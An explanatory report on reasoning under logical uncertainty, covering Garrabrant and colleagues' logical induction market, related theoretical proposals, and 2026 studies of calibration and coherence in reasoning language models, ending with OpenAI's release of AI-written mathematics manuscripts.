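Even the modest claim must require more than answering "50–50" to every question, since a one-line program could do that. People can usually do better in an unfamiliar field because some methods work almost everywhere. They can try a few small cases, as Euler did, or look for a consequence that is easier to check. Pólya stated his patterns for any claims A and B, so they apply to a tax rule as well as to a theorem. However, the experiments with the fortress story suggest that people who know a general method often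 need a reminder to use it.

Asking someone else may be the most widely applicable method. A person who has never heard of complexity classes can read that 99% of the experts in Gasarch's poll think P differs from NP, and reasonably become confident that it does. This takes language and some knowledge of how reliable different people are, but no skill in mathematics. The same knowledge helps with a chess position, a theorem or a point of law. A chess engine can't consult anyone, which limits its range however good its own estimates are.

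## What would a method for every logical claim look like?

People can form some estimate of how likely almost any claim they understand is to be true, but nobody can write down the procedure they follow. Logicians and computer scientists have tried to design a procedure from scratch that would assign a probability to any sentence of a formal language and improve its probabilities the longer it ran.

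Researchers usually write logical claims in the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. This language can express the claims that a number is prime, that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2), or that a certain computer program outputs 7. It can also express the claim that White wins from a given chess position, because a programmer can write the rules of chess as a program. A procedure that handled all these claims well would have the range that chess engines lack, and researchers could learn from its design what that range requires.

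The logician Haim Gaifman described the ideal in 1964. Coherent probabilities for every sentence in a language amount to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways of making each sentence true or false. No program can compute these probabilities, since they give probability 1 to every theorem. In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Gaifman therefore required coherence only within a limited stock of sentences and deductions, which can change as the reasoner thinks. A reasoner can use such a requirement to detect when its credences clash, but many sets of credences satisfy it, including some very unreasonable ones.

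### Two partial answers

A simple program can eventually give probability 1 to every theorem and to nothing else. It starts by giving every sentence probability 0, searches through all possible proofs, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Its probabilities are useless for sentences it hasn't yet proved, because they are all 0.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, asked for sensible probabilities before proofs are available. Suppose a fast program can list triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is true. Proving this for each triple may take far longer than writing the triple down. An inductively coherent procedure must still, at stage n, give the sentences in the nth triple probabilities whose sum approaches 1 as n grows. It must also push the probability of a contradiction towards 0, and its probabilities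 must converge along any chain of sentences that a fast program can list and in which each sentence implies the next.

These conditions imply that if a fast program lists theorems, the theorems' probabilities must go to 1, however long the proofs are. This is because each theorem forms a triple with two copies of a contradiction, and the contradictions' probabilities go to 0.

The paper also gives a procedure that meets the conditions. It draws programs at random, favouring short ones, and reads each program's output as a list of sentences. It accepts a list unless it can find a contradiction with what it has already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure ends up accepting it.

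The procedure isn't guaranteed to give a probability of 0.1 to "the googolth digit of pi is 7". The probability it gives depends on which short programs happen to output claims about that digit, not on how often 7s appear in pi.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor worked on frequencies instead in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016). Their procedure uses the results of small computations to predict those of larger ones. It does this by choosing among forecasters, which are programs that may predict some results and abstain on others. This is difficult because larger computations take longer, so their results arrive with increasing delays.

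Long delays can make a reckless forecaster look good. Suppose two forecasters predict one coin toss once, a second toss 10 times, a third 100 times, a fourth 1,000 times, and so on, and learn the result of each toss only after making all their predictions about it. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. A sensible forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and loses 0.25 each time, or about 278 over the first four tosses. A gambler always gives heads a probability of 1. If the fourth toss lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, all on the first three tosses, and is well ahead. If the fifth toss lands tails, the gambler falls far behind, and the two can keep overtaking each other forever.

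In the paper's solution, the procedure compares two forecasters only on predictions made after the result of the previous one is known, so each toss counts once. The comparison then shows that the gambler's average loss per toss is 0.5, while the sensible forecaster's is 0.25. With this scoring, the procedure's predictions approach the best possible ones on any series of results that some forecaster in the pool already predicts optimally. This is a strong assumption, because somebody has to put such a forecaster in the pool.

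Each procedure lacks what the other has. The first only accepts or rejects statements such as "the digit is 7", so it can't use a forecaster whose best answer is a probability of 0.1. The second scores forecasters on their records, but it doesn't ensure that the probabilities of "the digit is 7" and "the digit is not 7" add up to 1. Soares found neither paper especially compelling on its own. He found it more interesting that the simple brute-force methods for the two goals seemed incompatible, and he credits the attempts to combine them with producing a much more general theory.

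### A market in sentences

Logical induction assigns a probability to every logical claim. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a stock market. Every claim has a share worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the procedure posts a price for each share, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. A price of 30 cents means the procedure gives the claim a probability of 0.3.

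A separate process proves theorems and adds them to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A theorem's price is supposed to be high before the theorem appears on the list.

A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and issues orders. It has to be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The size of its orders must also change smoothly with the prices, because sentences can refer to their own prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. If it is 50 cents, the sentence is false and everyone should sell. If traders switch gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which they do neither. If they switched abruptly, there would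 be no such price, and the market could not settle.

The central definition is that of a trader exploiting, or beating, the market. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader's holdings have some value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and the worlds plausible on each, its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit.

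For instance, a trader might buy ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If "X or Y" then appears on the list of theorems, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if nobody ever proves X or Y separately. A trader who could repeat this forever would exploit the market.

A logical inductor is a procedure whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, presents it as a partial solution to the problem of reasoners who don't know everything that follows from what they know. The approach weakens the Dutch book argument. Under the old standard, a reasoner was irrational if it bought even one 49-cent ticket on a false claim about pi. A logical inductor may lose such bets, as long as no efficient program can keep winning them from it.

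### How the procedure finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by building one. With a single trader, it is simple to find a price at which the trader can't make money. Suppose the trader thinks a share is worth $0.70 and orders 0.7 − p shares at a price of p dollars, where a negative order is a sale. At $0.70 it orders nothing, so it can't make money.

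With two traders, the procedure looks for a price at which their orders cancel. Suppose one orders 2 × (0.9 − p) shares and the other orders 0.3 − p. Then

2 × (0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 2.1 − 3p

which is 0 at a price of 0.7. This is the average of the two opinions, with the first counting twice as much because that trader bets twice as heavily.

The full procedure does the same with every efficient trader at once:

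1. It works through a list of all efficient traders, taking more of them into account each day.
2. It gives each trader a range of budgets, $1, $2, $3 and so on, with a separate copy of the trader for each. It cuts back any order that could take a copy's losses past its budget in some plausible world.
3. It adds the copies' orders together with shrinking weights, so that all of them combined can lose only a limited amount.
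4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the orders change smoothly. The procedure allows a gain of at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, 12.5 on the third and so on, which never adds up to more than a dollar.

Suppose that some trader exploited these prices. Its losses would be limited, so a copy with a large enough budget would trade without interference, and its gains would grow without limit. The other copies could cancel only a limited amount of these gains. The combined trader would then gain more than a dollar, which step 4 rules out.

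### A remote digit of pi

To see how a price gets to 0.1, let sentence n be "the 10ⁿth decimal digit of pi is 7", so that sentence 100 is about the googolth digit. On day n, an efficient trader has far too little time to compute the 10ⁿth digit by any known method.

Suppose the market keeps pricing each of these sentences at 30 cents on its day. A trader can sell one share, wait until the digit appears on the list of theorems, and then sell another. The trader receives 30 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents. If the price were 4 cents, a trader could buy instead and gain 6 cents on average. Only prices that approach 10 cents leave no profit from buying or selling.

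The trader has to wait. If it sold a thousand shares before anyone had computed any of the digits, it would lose $700 in the plausible world where all thousand digits are 7. With larger and larger batches, its possible losses would have no limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market. Waiting is also the fix that the paper on delayed results applied to the gamblers.

The argument depends on the digits looking random to every efficient trader. If a fast method could pick out digits that were 7 a fifth of the time, a trader could bet on those digits, and the prices of those bets would have to move to 20 cents. Nobody has proved that pi has no such pattern. There are similar sentences for the other nine digits, and the ten prices must add up to about a dollar. If they added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one of each and be sure of getting a dollar back. So if the digits look random,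 each price stays near 10 cents until the digit is known, when one price rises to a dollar and the others fall to zero.

This simple trader is also extremely slow. If it sells a share in sentence 100 on day 100, a proof of the digit's value, written out in the ordinary way, can't be expected until about day 10¹⁰⁰, and only then does the trader sell its next share. Cleverer traders would profit sooner, but the argument that the price approaches 0.1 doesn't rely on them, so it gives very little idea of when the price gets close.

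### What the theory guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that philosophers and computer scientists had wanted from a good reasoner. They designed their procedure to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit. Ten more turned out to follow, usually because a market without the property would hand some trader a steady income. The main guarantees are these:

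- The price of every sentence settles down, and the final prices are fully coherent. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- If a fast program lists theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches a dollar, even if its proof is far out of reach. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.
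- Prices come to respect logical relations before anyone settles the sentences involved. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs on each new input come to add up to about a dollar.
- Among sentences priced near 80 cents, about 80% are true, provided that this fraction settles down at all.
- If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its final price is strictly between nothing and a dollar.
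- The procedure has accurate beliefs about its own current prices, and it trusts its future prices more than its present ones.

The proviso about calibration also matters outside the theory. Imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, where each block has its own remote digit, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. But just after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences it rated at 0.5 will have been true, so it will look badly calibrated. A calibration test on chess positions would have the same problem if many of them came from the same few games.

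No procedure could have all 17 properties. One of them, which goes back to Gaifman, concerns claims about every number, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". If such a claim is true, a reasoner's confidence in it should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more cases. No computable procedure can do this for all such claims and also be coherent in the limit.

### What it doesn't guarantee

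Every guarantee about logical inductors concerns what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets all its prices to zero on day 23, or on each of the first million days. Their paper begins by asking how much more confident people should have become in the twin prime conjecture after Yitang Zhang proved a bound on gaps between primes. The theory gives no figure, because two logical inductors can disagree about the conjecture by any amount on any given day.

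The guarantees are almost useless for chess. Chess has finitely many positions, so a logical inductor could give inaccurate probabilities for all of them until it had worked out the true results, and still satisfy the theorems, which are about infinite lists. Stockfish is a better guide to who is winning than anything the theory guarantees.

The procedure is also hopelessly impractical, as its inventors say. It assigns probabilities to more and more sentences, whether or not anyone needs them, and has no way to judge whether a calculation is worth the computing time. Of the six tests from earlier in this report, it does best on range and coherence, where engines are weakest. It fails the test of choosing what to compute, which KataGo passes at least in part.

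### A general method made of narrow parts

A trader can be as narrow as Deep Blue, trading in one kind of sentence and placing no orders for the rest. One trader might use only the rule that about a tenth of pi's remote digits are 7s. Another might sell shares in "N is prime" whenever the digits of N add up to a multiple of 3. A third might run a chess engine and bet on who is winning.

Other traders are narrow in a different way, because they use only a relation between sentences, with no other information about the sentences themselves. Suppose the bets of a specialist in one field bring X to 60 cents, and those of a specialist in another bring Y to 50 cents. A third trader bets on the fact that X implies Y. It buys Y and sells X until Y costs at least as much as X. The first specialist's information about X has now changed the price of Y, although neither specialist has any information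 about the other's field.

So a method that covers every logical claim can consist of narrow predictors that trade in a market, limits on what each may lose, and a rule for setting prices. No part needs a special faculty for handling uncertainty in general. The method is general because the traders together cover many kinds of claim and the market enforces coherence across them. A chess engine with a budget and an account at this market could contribute its estimates unchanged, which counts against the idea that such estimates are the wrong kind of thing to use in general reasoning.

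A defender of the divide can reasonably reply that the pool differs from an ordinary collection of specialists because it contains every efficient program, including very broad ones and ones that suit fields nobody has thought of yet. That is why the procedure can cope with unfamiliar questions. A pool of only a chess engine, a prime tester and an emulator of aircraft wings would handle just those three kinds of question unless something supplied new predictors. Logical induction supplies them by running through all possible programs, which takes an impractical amount of computation, whereas people acquire them by learning. The theory shows that breadth doesn't require a new kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't solve the problem of acquiring breadth with a practical amount of computation.

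It is also only a proof of what is possible. Nothing in it implies that people's judgments come from anything like a market.

### The reviewers' objections

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), several computer scientists doubted that such work would ever be relevant to real systems. The reviewers had read the two partial results and a paper on self-reference in a theorem-proving program, but not *Logical Induction*, which came out at about the same time as Soares's replies.

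One reviewer of the self-reference paper expected real agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic where it helps but don't fundamentally work by proving theorems. Soares agreed that they would rely on heuristics. But he argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if the method it approximates wouldn't work, so it is worth finding out which ideal methods are sound.

The objection is weaker against logical induction than against the paper it was aimed at. The traders are heuristics that profit by guessing accurately before a proof is available, and proofs serve only to settle their bets.

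Another reviewer cared more about whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not" than about what a reasoner does eventually. Inductive coherence allows a procedure to be certain of something false now if it would correct the mistake with more computation. An external reviewer added that someone who must act soon needs to know how far the current probability is from the final one, and suspected that no program could work this out in general.

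Soares accepted that the behaviour of fixed systems was a good subject, but he thought machine-learning researchers were already well placed to study it, so MIRI could add more elsewhere. He answered the complaint that the procedure for inductive coherence takes exponential time or worse by saying that existing theories of ideal reasoning weren't computable at all, so a very slow procedure was progress. These replies defend MIRI's choice of problem, but they don't answer the objection as it applies to testing real systems. Someone who wants to know whether today's version of Leela handles uncertainty well still has to measure it, even with a theorem about the limit.

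The reviewer who preferred fixed systems gave AlphaGo as an example. In the reviewer's view, AlphaGo does something like theorem proving when it assigns probabilities to winning, and its estimates before and after a move should be consistent. The reviewer was fairly certain that a larger network and a larger search would make these estimates more consistent. The consistency checks on Leela, published seven years later, fit the prediction about search, since Leela's evaluations contradicted each other less often as it searched more positions.

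The same reviewer recommended studying particular flaws, such as one in Q-learning, a common way of training programs by reward. Q-learning tends to overrate its options because, much like minimax, it picks the highest of several noisy scores. A later version, double Q-learning, reduces the bias by choosing an option with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. This change improves how a narrow system handles its own uncertainty, and finding it didn't require a theory of all logical claims.

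### Agents that test promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer took up decision-making, which logical induction leaves out. Their agent faces a long series of choices and consults hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and predict its reward. On their account, a rational agent doesn't keep expecting more reward than it gets. It also keeps testing any hypothesis that predicts more reward than the agent expects, and follows those that deliver at least the reward they predicted.

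Suppose that in each round the agent can take either 30 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if some remote digit of pi is 7. One hypothesis is that the agent should take the ticket and will earn 90 cents by doing so. The agent tries this repeatedly, earns about 10 cents a round on average, and stops relying on that hypothesis. Another hypothesis is that the agent should take the 30 cents and will earn exactly that. The agent ends up taking the 30 cents in nearly every round, without computing the digits in advance.

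One way to build such an agent is to auction the right to make each decision. Hypotheses bid, and the winner pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that keeps bidding more than it earns runs out of money. As in the market for sentences, a hypothesis can specialise in one kind of decision, so this general method can also draw on narrow parts. It shares the market's weakness that its guarantees concern the long run.

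### Estimates from arguments

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center instead looked for a procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and arguments about it and returns a best guess. It would treat quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are related.

Twin primes show how this works. Near 10¹⁰⁰, about one number in 230 is prime. If N and N + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one N in 230², or 52,900. But N + 2 is odd whenever N is, which doubles the estimate to one in 26,450. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter, to about one in 35,300, because 3 divides neither number in 1/3 of cases, rather than the 4/9 that independence would suggest. Correcting for the larger primes in the same way brings the estimate to about one in 40,000.

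None of these steps is a proof, and a further argument could overturn any of them. Mathematicians reason like this all the time, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu could not find a general procedure that did it and had all the properties they wanted. Unlike a logical inductor, a heuristic estimator is supposed to give a reasonable answer about one particular quantity after a limited amount of work, which is much closer to what the critic of asymptotic results wanted.

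In 2025 Neyman put forward a related conjecture about circuits that scramble strings of bits reversibly. About a million 30-bit strings end in ten zeros. A random circuit has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning each of these into another string that ends in ten zeros, so this should happen about a thousand times. If it never happened for some circuit, that would be an astonishing coincidence unless something in the circuit's structure explained it. The conjecture is that, for strings of any length, every such circuit has an explanation short enough for a fast program to check. The program is given the explanation and doesn't have to find it, but no more than 1% of random circuits may have an explanation that it accepts. If the conjecture is false, some striking mathematical facts have no explanation that a limited reasoner could use.

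The center has also tried to estimate how neural networks behave from their weights. This is a logical question because the weights determine the output for every input. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks on which to practise making these estimates. One has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers about 95% of the time. The largest network of this type that the researchers fully understood had 32 parameters. Running the 432-parameter network on ten thousand random inputs is enough to measure its accuracy to within half a percentage point. The aim is to match that precision by reasoning from the weights, using no more computation than those runs.

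## Do language models reason about logical uncertainty across domains?

Language models are the first practical systems, apart from people, that will put a probability on almost any logical claim. One trained network can estimate how likely it is that a number is prime, that a program outputs 7, that White is winning a chess game, or that a lease allows the tenant to sublet. (The lease question is only partly logical, since it also depends on how a court would read the wording.) The argument about general intelligence can now draw on language models as well as people.

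Evidence from language models still can't isolate the effect of generality, because these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks. If a model handles unsettled claims well, that might be because of what it learned from this writing about doubt and probability.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, sometimes for thousands of tokens, before it answers. Developers usually train it on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward working that ends in the right answer. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a reasoning model can do more calculation on a question without receiving new data.

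### Three places to find a credence

Suppose someone asks a model whether 1,000,003 is prime and tells it to answer in one word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "yes" gets 0.8 and "no" gets 0.2, the obvious interpretation is that the model has a credence of 0.8 that the number is prime.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret for longer answers. "Five cents" and "The ball costs $0.05" make the same claim, so the model splits its probability between them. Once a reasoning model's working contains an answer, the model will usually repeat it with a probability near 1, but that probability measures how likely the model is to copy its own conclusion.

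A second source is stated confidence, where the model writes a figure such as "70%" beside its answer. The third is agreement between repeated samples. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different reasoning each time. If 14 of 20 attempts at the bat-and-ball problem end in 5 cents, the estimate for that answer is 0.7. But if a model makes the common mistake nearly every time, most samples will agree on the wrong answer.

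*CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to give better confidence figures, uses stated confidence because it is easy to extract from reasoning models. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper arguing for a different kind of model, objects that a stated figure is only more generated text. On this view, models learn the phrases people use to sound sure or unsure, but not how reliable those people are.

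That is a fair suspicion about a model trained only on human writing. But developers can also reward a model for giving figures that match its record, and those figures then reflect its own successes and failures. Either way, one can measure whether the figures carry information.

A model's stated uncertainty may also fail Rosa's requirement that uncertainty must function as uncertainty. If a model writes that it is 60% sure of a lemma and then uses the lemma as if it were established, the 60% estimate had no effect on its reasoning. A model that went back to check the lemma would have a better claim to being uncertain.

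### Calibration on mathematics and logic

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Those models answered without reasoning at length first, so researchers have had to test calibration again in reasoning models.

The expected calibration error, which was also used for image classifiers, measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out a flaw in this measure. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always gives a confidence of 0.6 has an error of 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

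Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The model that always gives a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.5, and a model that rates every right answer above every wrong one scores 1.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since replaced by newer releases, for their confidence before and after solving problems. On logical reasoning, the calibration error was 0.483 for GPT-5.4 before solving and 0.472 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after solving. These errors are very large. A model that reported 95% confidence on every problem and got 48% of them right would have an error of 0.47. Both models did better on trivia, which mostly depends on knowledge about the world.

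Still, the estimates were somewhat informative. Those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before solving logic problems had an AUROC of 0.767, so the model passed the test of graded estimates, though it was badly calibrated.

The newest models are hard to test on ordinary mathematics because they make so few mistakes. A model that gets 990 of 1,000 questions right and claims 99% confidence in every answer looks perfectly calibrated, and it leaves only ten errors to study. Partly for this reason, *DirEAG* (2026), which combines a model's stated confidence across several attempts at a problem, used moderate-sized open models. It concludes that stated confidence is useful evidence but needs further processing before it can be used as a probability, much as an engine's score needs a fitted curve to convert it to a percentage.

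A model may also contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a network's internal activity, on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The probe used the activity just before the final answer to predict whether that answer would be right. On mathematics tests that differed from its training problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and a calibration error of 0.083, compared with 0.752 and 0.270 for confidence taken from the model's output.

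The probe's advantage over stated confidence was smaller after the researchers trained the model itself to be calibrated. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for stated confidence. But rescaled stated confidence had a lower calibration error, at 0.125 against 0.143 for the probe.

The researchers trained the probe on examples of right and wrong answers, so the probe may have supplied the connection between the model's activity and the likelihood of error. If nothing in the model uses that connection, the information is available only to an outside observer. The probe's results therefore don't establish that the untrained model was uncertain but didn't report it.

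### Confidence before and after thinking

To test whether computation leads a model to revise its confidence, researchers can compare its confidence before and after it solves a problem. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 1,800 questions in each subject and found that confidence was nearly always better calibrated afterwards. The gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics, where AUROC also rose substantially. Working through a problem apparently reveals signs of trouble that the question alone doesn't.

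*Beyond Calibration* reports one clear exception, in which solving logic problems raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error from 0.341 to 0.472 and lowered its AUROC from 0.767 to 0.695. Evidently, a long argument can raise a model's confidence whether or not the argument is sound. This result is consistent with the typical improvement that the other study found, but it means that extra thinking won't reliably improve a given model's estimates in a given field.

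The comparison is also imperfect because it involves two different quantities, which *CALIBER* distinguishes. Before thinking, the model estimates the chance that it will solve the problem. Afterwards, it estimates the chance that the answer it has just written is right. If a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten, the best estimate beforehand is 0.6 every time. A model that could judge its own work perfectly afterwards would give 1 to the six correct answers and 0 to the four wrong ones.

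The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, shows what thinking could gain. The estimate of 0.6 scores

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

and the perfect judge scores 0. Both are perfectly calibrated. An attempt to solve the problem should therefore push confidence towards the extremes, and it does harm when it pushes the wrong answers up along with the right ones.

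The estimate a model makes before answering isn't purely logical either, because it forecasts what the model will write, which depends on randomly chosen tokens. The estimate it makes after answering is about whether a fixed answer to a fixed problem is correct, which in mathematics is a logical claim. A chess engine's forecast of the result of its next game differs in the same way from its estimate of the result under perfect play.

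### Deciding how long to think

Language models do worst at choosing what to compute, or at least that is where the evidence of their ability is weakest. Early reasoning models could waste a lot of computation. In 2024, Xingyu Chen and colleagues described one that produced 13 solutions when asked for 2 plus 3.

For *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but beyond a certain size they wrote less and failed, even though they had room to continue. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others required a list of moves too long for the models to write out.

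Giving up early is sensible when a problem is out of reach, because further calculation has little value. But stopping counts as good judgement only if it depends on the chance of success, and a token count can't show whether it does. The models in that study are also more than a year old.

Companies now let users choose a low, medium or high level of effort, so the model only partly decides how long to reason. Within a given setting, the length still varies widely. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave the same probability problems to seven recent models and found that they averaged between 400 and 16,900 reasoning tokens per answer. Models that reasoned longer were not more coherent, and longer reasoning was not associated with more coherent answers to reworded versions of the same question.

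This study measured coherence and wasn't designed to test how models allocate effort. A direct test would fix the total number of tokens and let the model divide them among problems. For example, 50 problems might need 100 tokens each and another 50 might need 1,900 each, with a total budget of 100,000. Giving every problem 1,000 tokens would solve only the easy half, while a model that could tell which problems were hard would solve them all. Comparing the model's score with that of an equal split would measure how much its uncertainty estimates help in practice, as the Elo gains did for KataGo.

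### Claims, negations and conjunctions

Models usually pass the simplest test of coherence, which is whether a claim and its negation sum to 1. To score violations, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) returns to the idea of a bookmaker. A trader moves the forecasts for the claim and its negation to a pair that sums to 1, and the score is the profit that the trader can guarantee. If the model gives probability p to the claim and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

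−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For the person who gave 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, the trader moves the credences to about 0.60 and 0.40 and earns 0.043 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.99 and 0.21 also add up to 1.2, but the trader earns 0.145 from them because this formula penalizes mistakes near certainty more heavily.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's answers should fit together even when each question is asked in a separate conversation, because separate prompts are separate measurements of one set of credences. Suppose someone is asked in a phone call on Monday how likely rain is on a given day, and in another call on Tuesday how likely both rain and cold are on that same day. If nothing had changed between the calls, it would be incoherent for them to think the second more likely.

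Potash used a harder test, in which the model has to work through something that the question leaves out. For example, a model reads the track record of a news source, which may be careful or careless, and then a report from that source. It answers separate questions about whether the source is careful, whether the report is true if the source is careful, and whether it is true if the source is careless. Suppose it gives 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. Then the report should be true with probability

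0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

If the model gives 0.85 when asked directly, its probabilities are incoherent. Potash measures the gap in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), and here the gap is 0.47.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across rewordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
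| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. The third column shows the persistent gap, which separates inconsistent judgements from answers that only vary with the wording. Potash calculates it differently from the average and on a smaller set of questions, so it can exceed the average. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's errors mostly cancel out across rephrasings of a question, while Gemini's mostly remain. The study has a single author and bases each average on 90 test items, and the margins of error for the persistent gaps of Claude Opus, Grok and GLM all include zero.

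The items that state every probability are the most relevant to logical uncertainty, because their answers follow from the prompt by arithmetic. The models had little trouble with most of these. The gaps were larger in stories where the target claim was a conjunction of several linked claims and the model had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers. Gemini's average gap on these stories was 0.64 and Claude Haiku's was 0.80, compared with about 0.1 for both on verbal questions with a simpler structure.

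Claude Haiku tended to rate conjunctions too high relative to their parts, erring in the same direction as most people did on the Linda problem. Gemini tended to rate them too low. Language models therefore don't all make the same error here, and they may not all use the same method either.

In every model, answers with larger gaps were also further from the truth, and errors were between 2.2 and 4.8 times as large on clearly incoherent answers as on coherent ones. Part of this is unavoidable, because two estimates that disagree can't both be right. But a system can use the gap to direct its effort with little extra computation, by answering the question when it is asked in two ways and reasoning longer if the answers conflict.

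Implications between open mathematical questions would make a good further test. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly that no method can solve satisfiability problems in much less than exponential time. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, describes the hypothesis as long assumed to be true. The hypothesis implies that P differs from NP, so a coherent reasoner can't consider it more probable than P differing from NP.

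Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.95 in P ≠ NP and 0.80 in the hypothesis. Its credence that the hypothesis is false is then 0.20, of which 0.15 is for the case where P ≠ NP is still true. If the disproof holds up, its credence in P ≠ NP should fall to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. An experimenter could ask a model for these credences in separate conversations, then tell it about the disproof in another and check whether its new credence in P ≠ NP matches the value calculated from its earlier answers.

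### Solving problems and doubting the answers

Language models have become extremely good at mathematics despite these weaknesses. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, which tracks models' progress partly through a set of expert-level problems called FrontierMath, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

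About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors, and a day later it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

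Infobae reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean version. If he is correct, the model's record at solving open problems is very impressive, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model could have picked out the bad proofs.

That depends on whether the model itself separated the successes from the failures. If it discarded the thousands of failed attempts and let only a few bad ones through, it was very good at doubting its own answers. If a separate checker or OpenAI's staff did most of the sorting, the release shows only that the model often succeeds. The reports disagree even about who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited its own internal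 audit.

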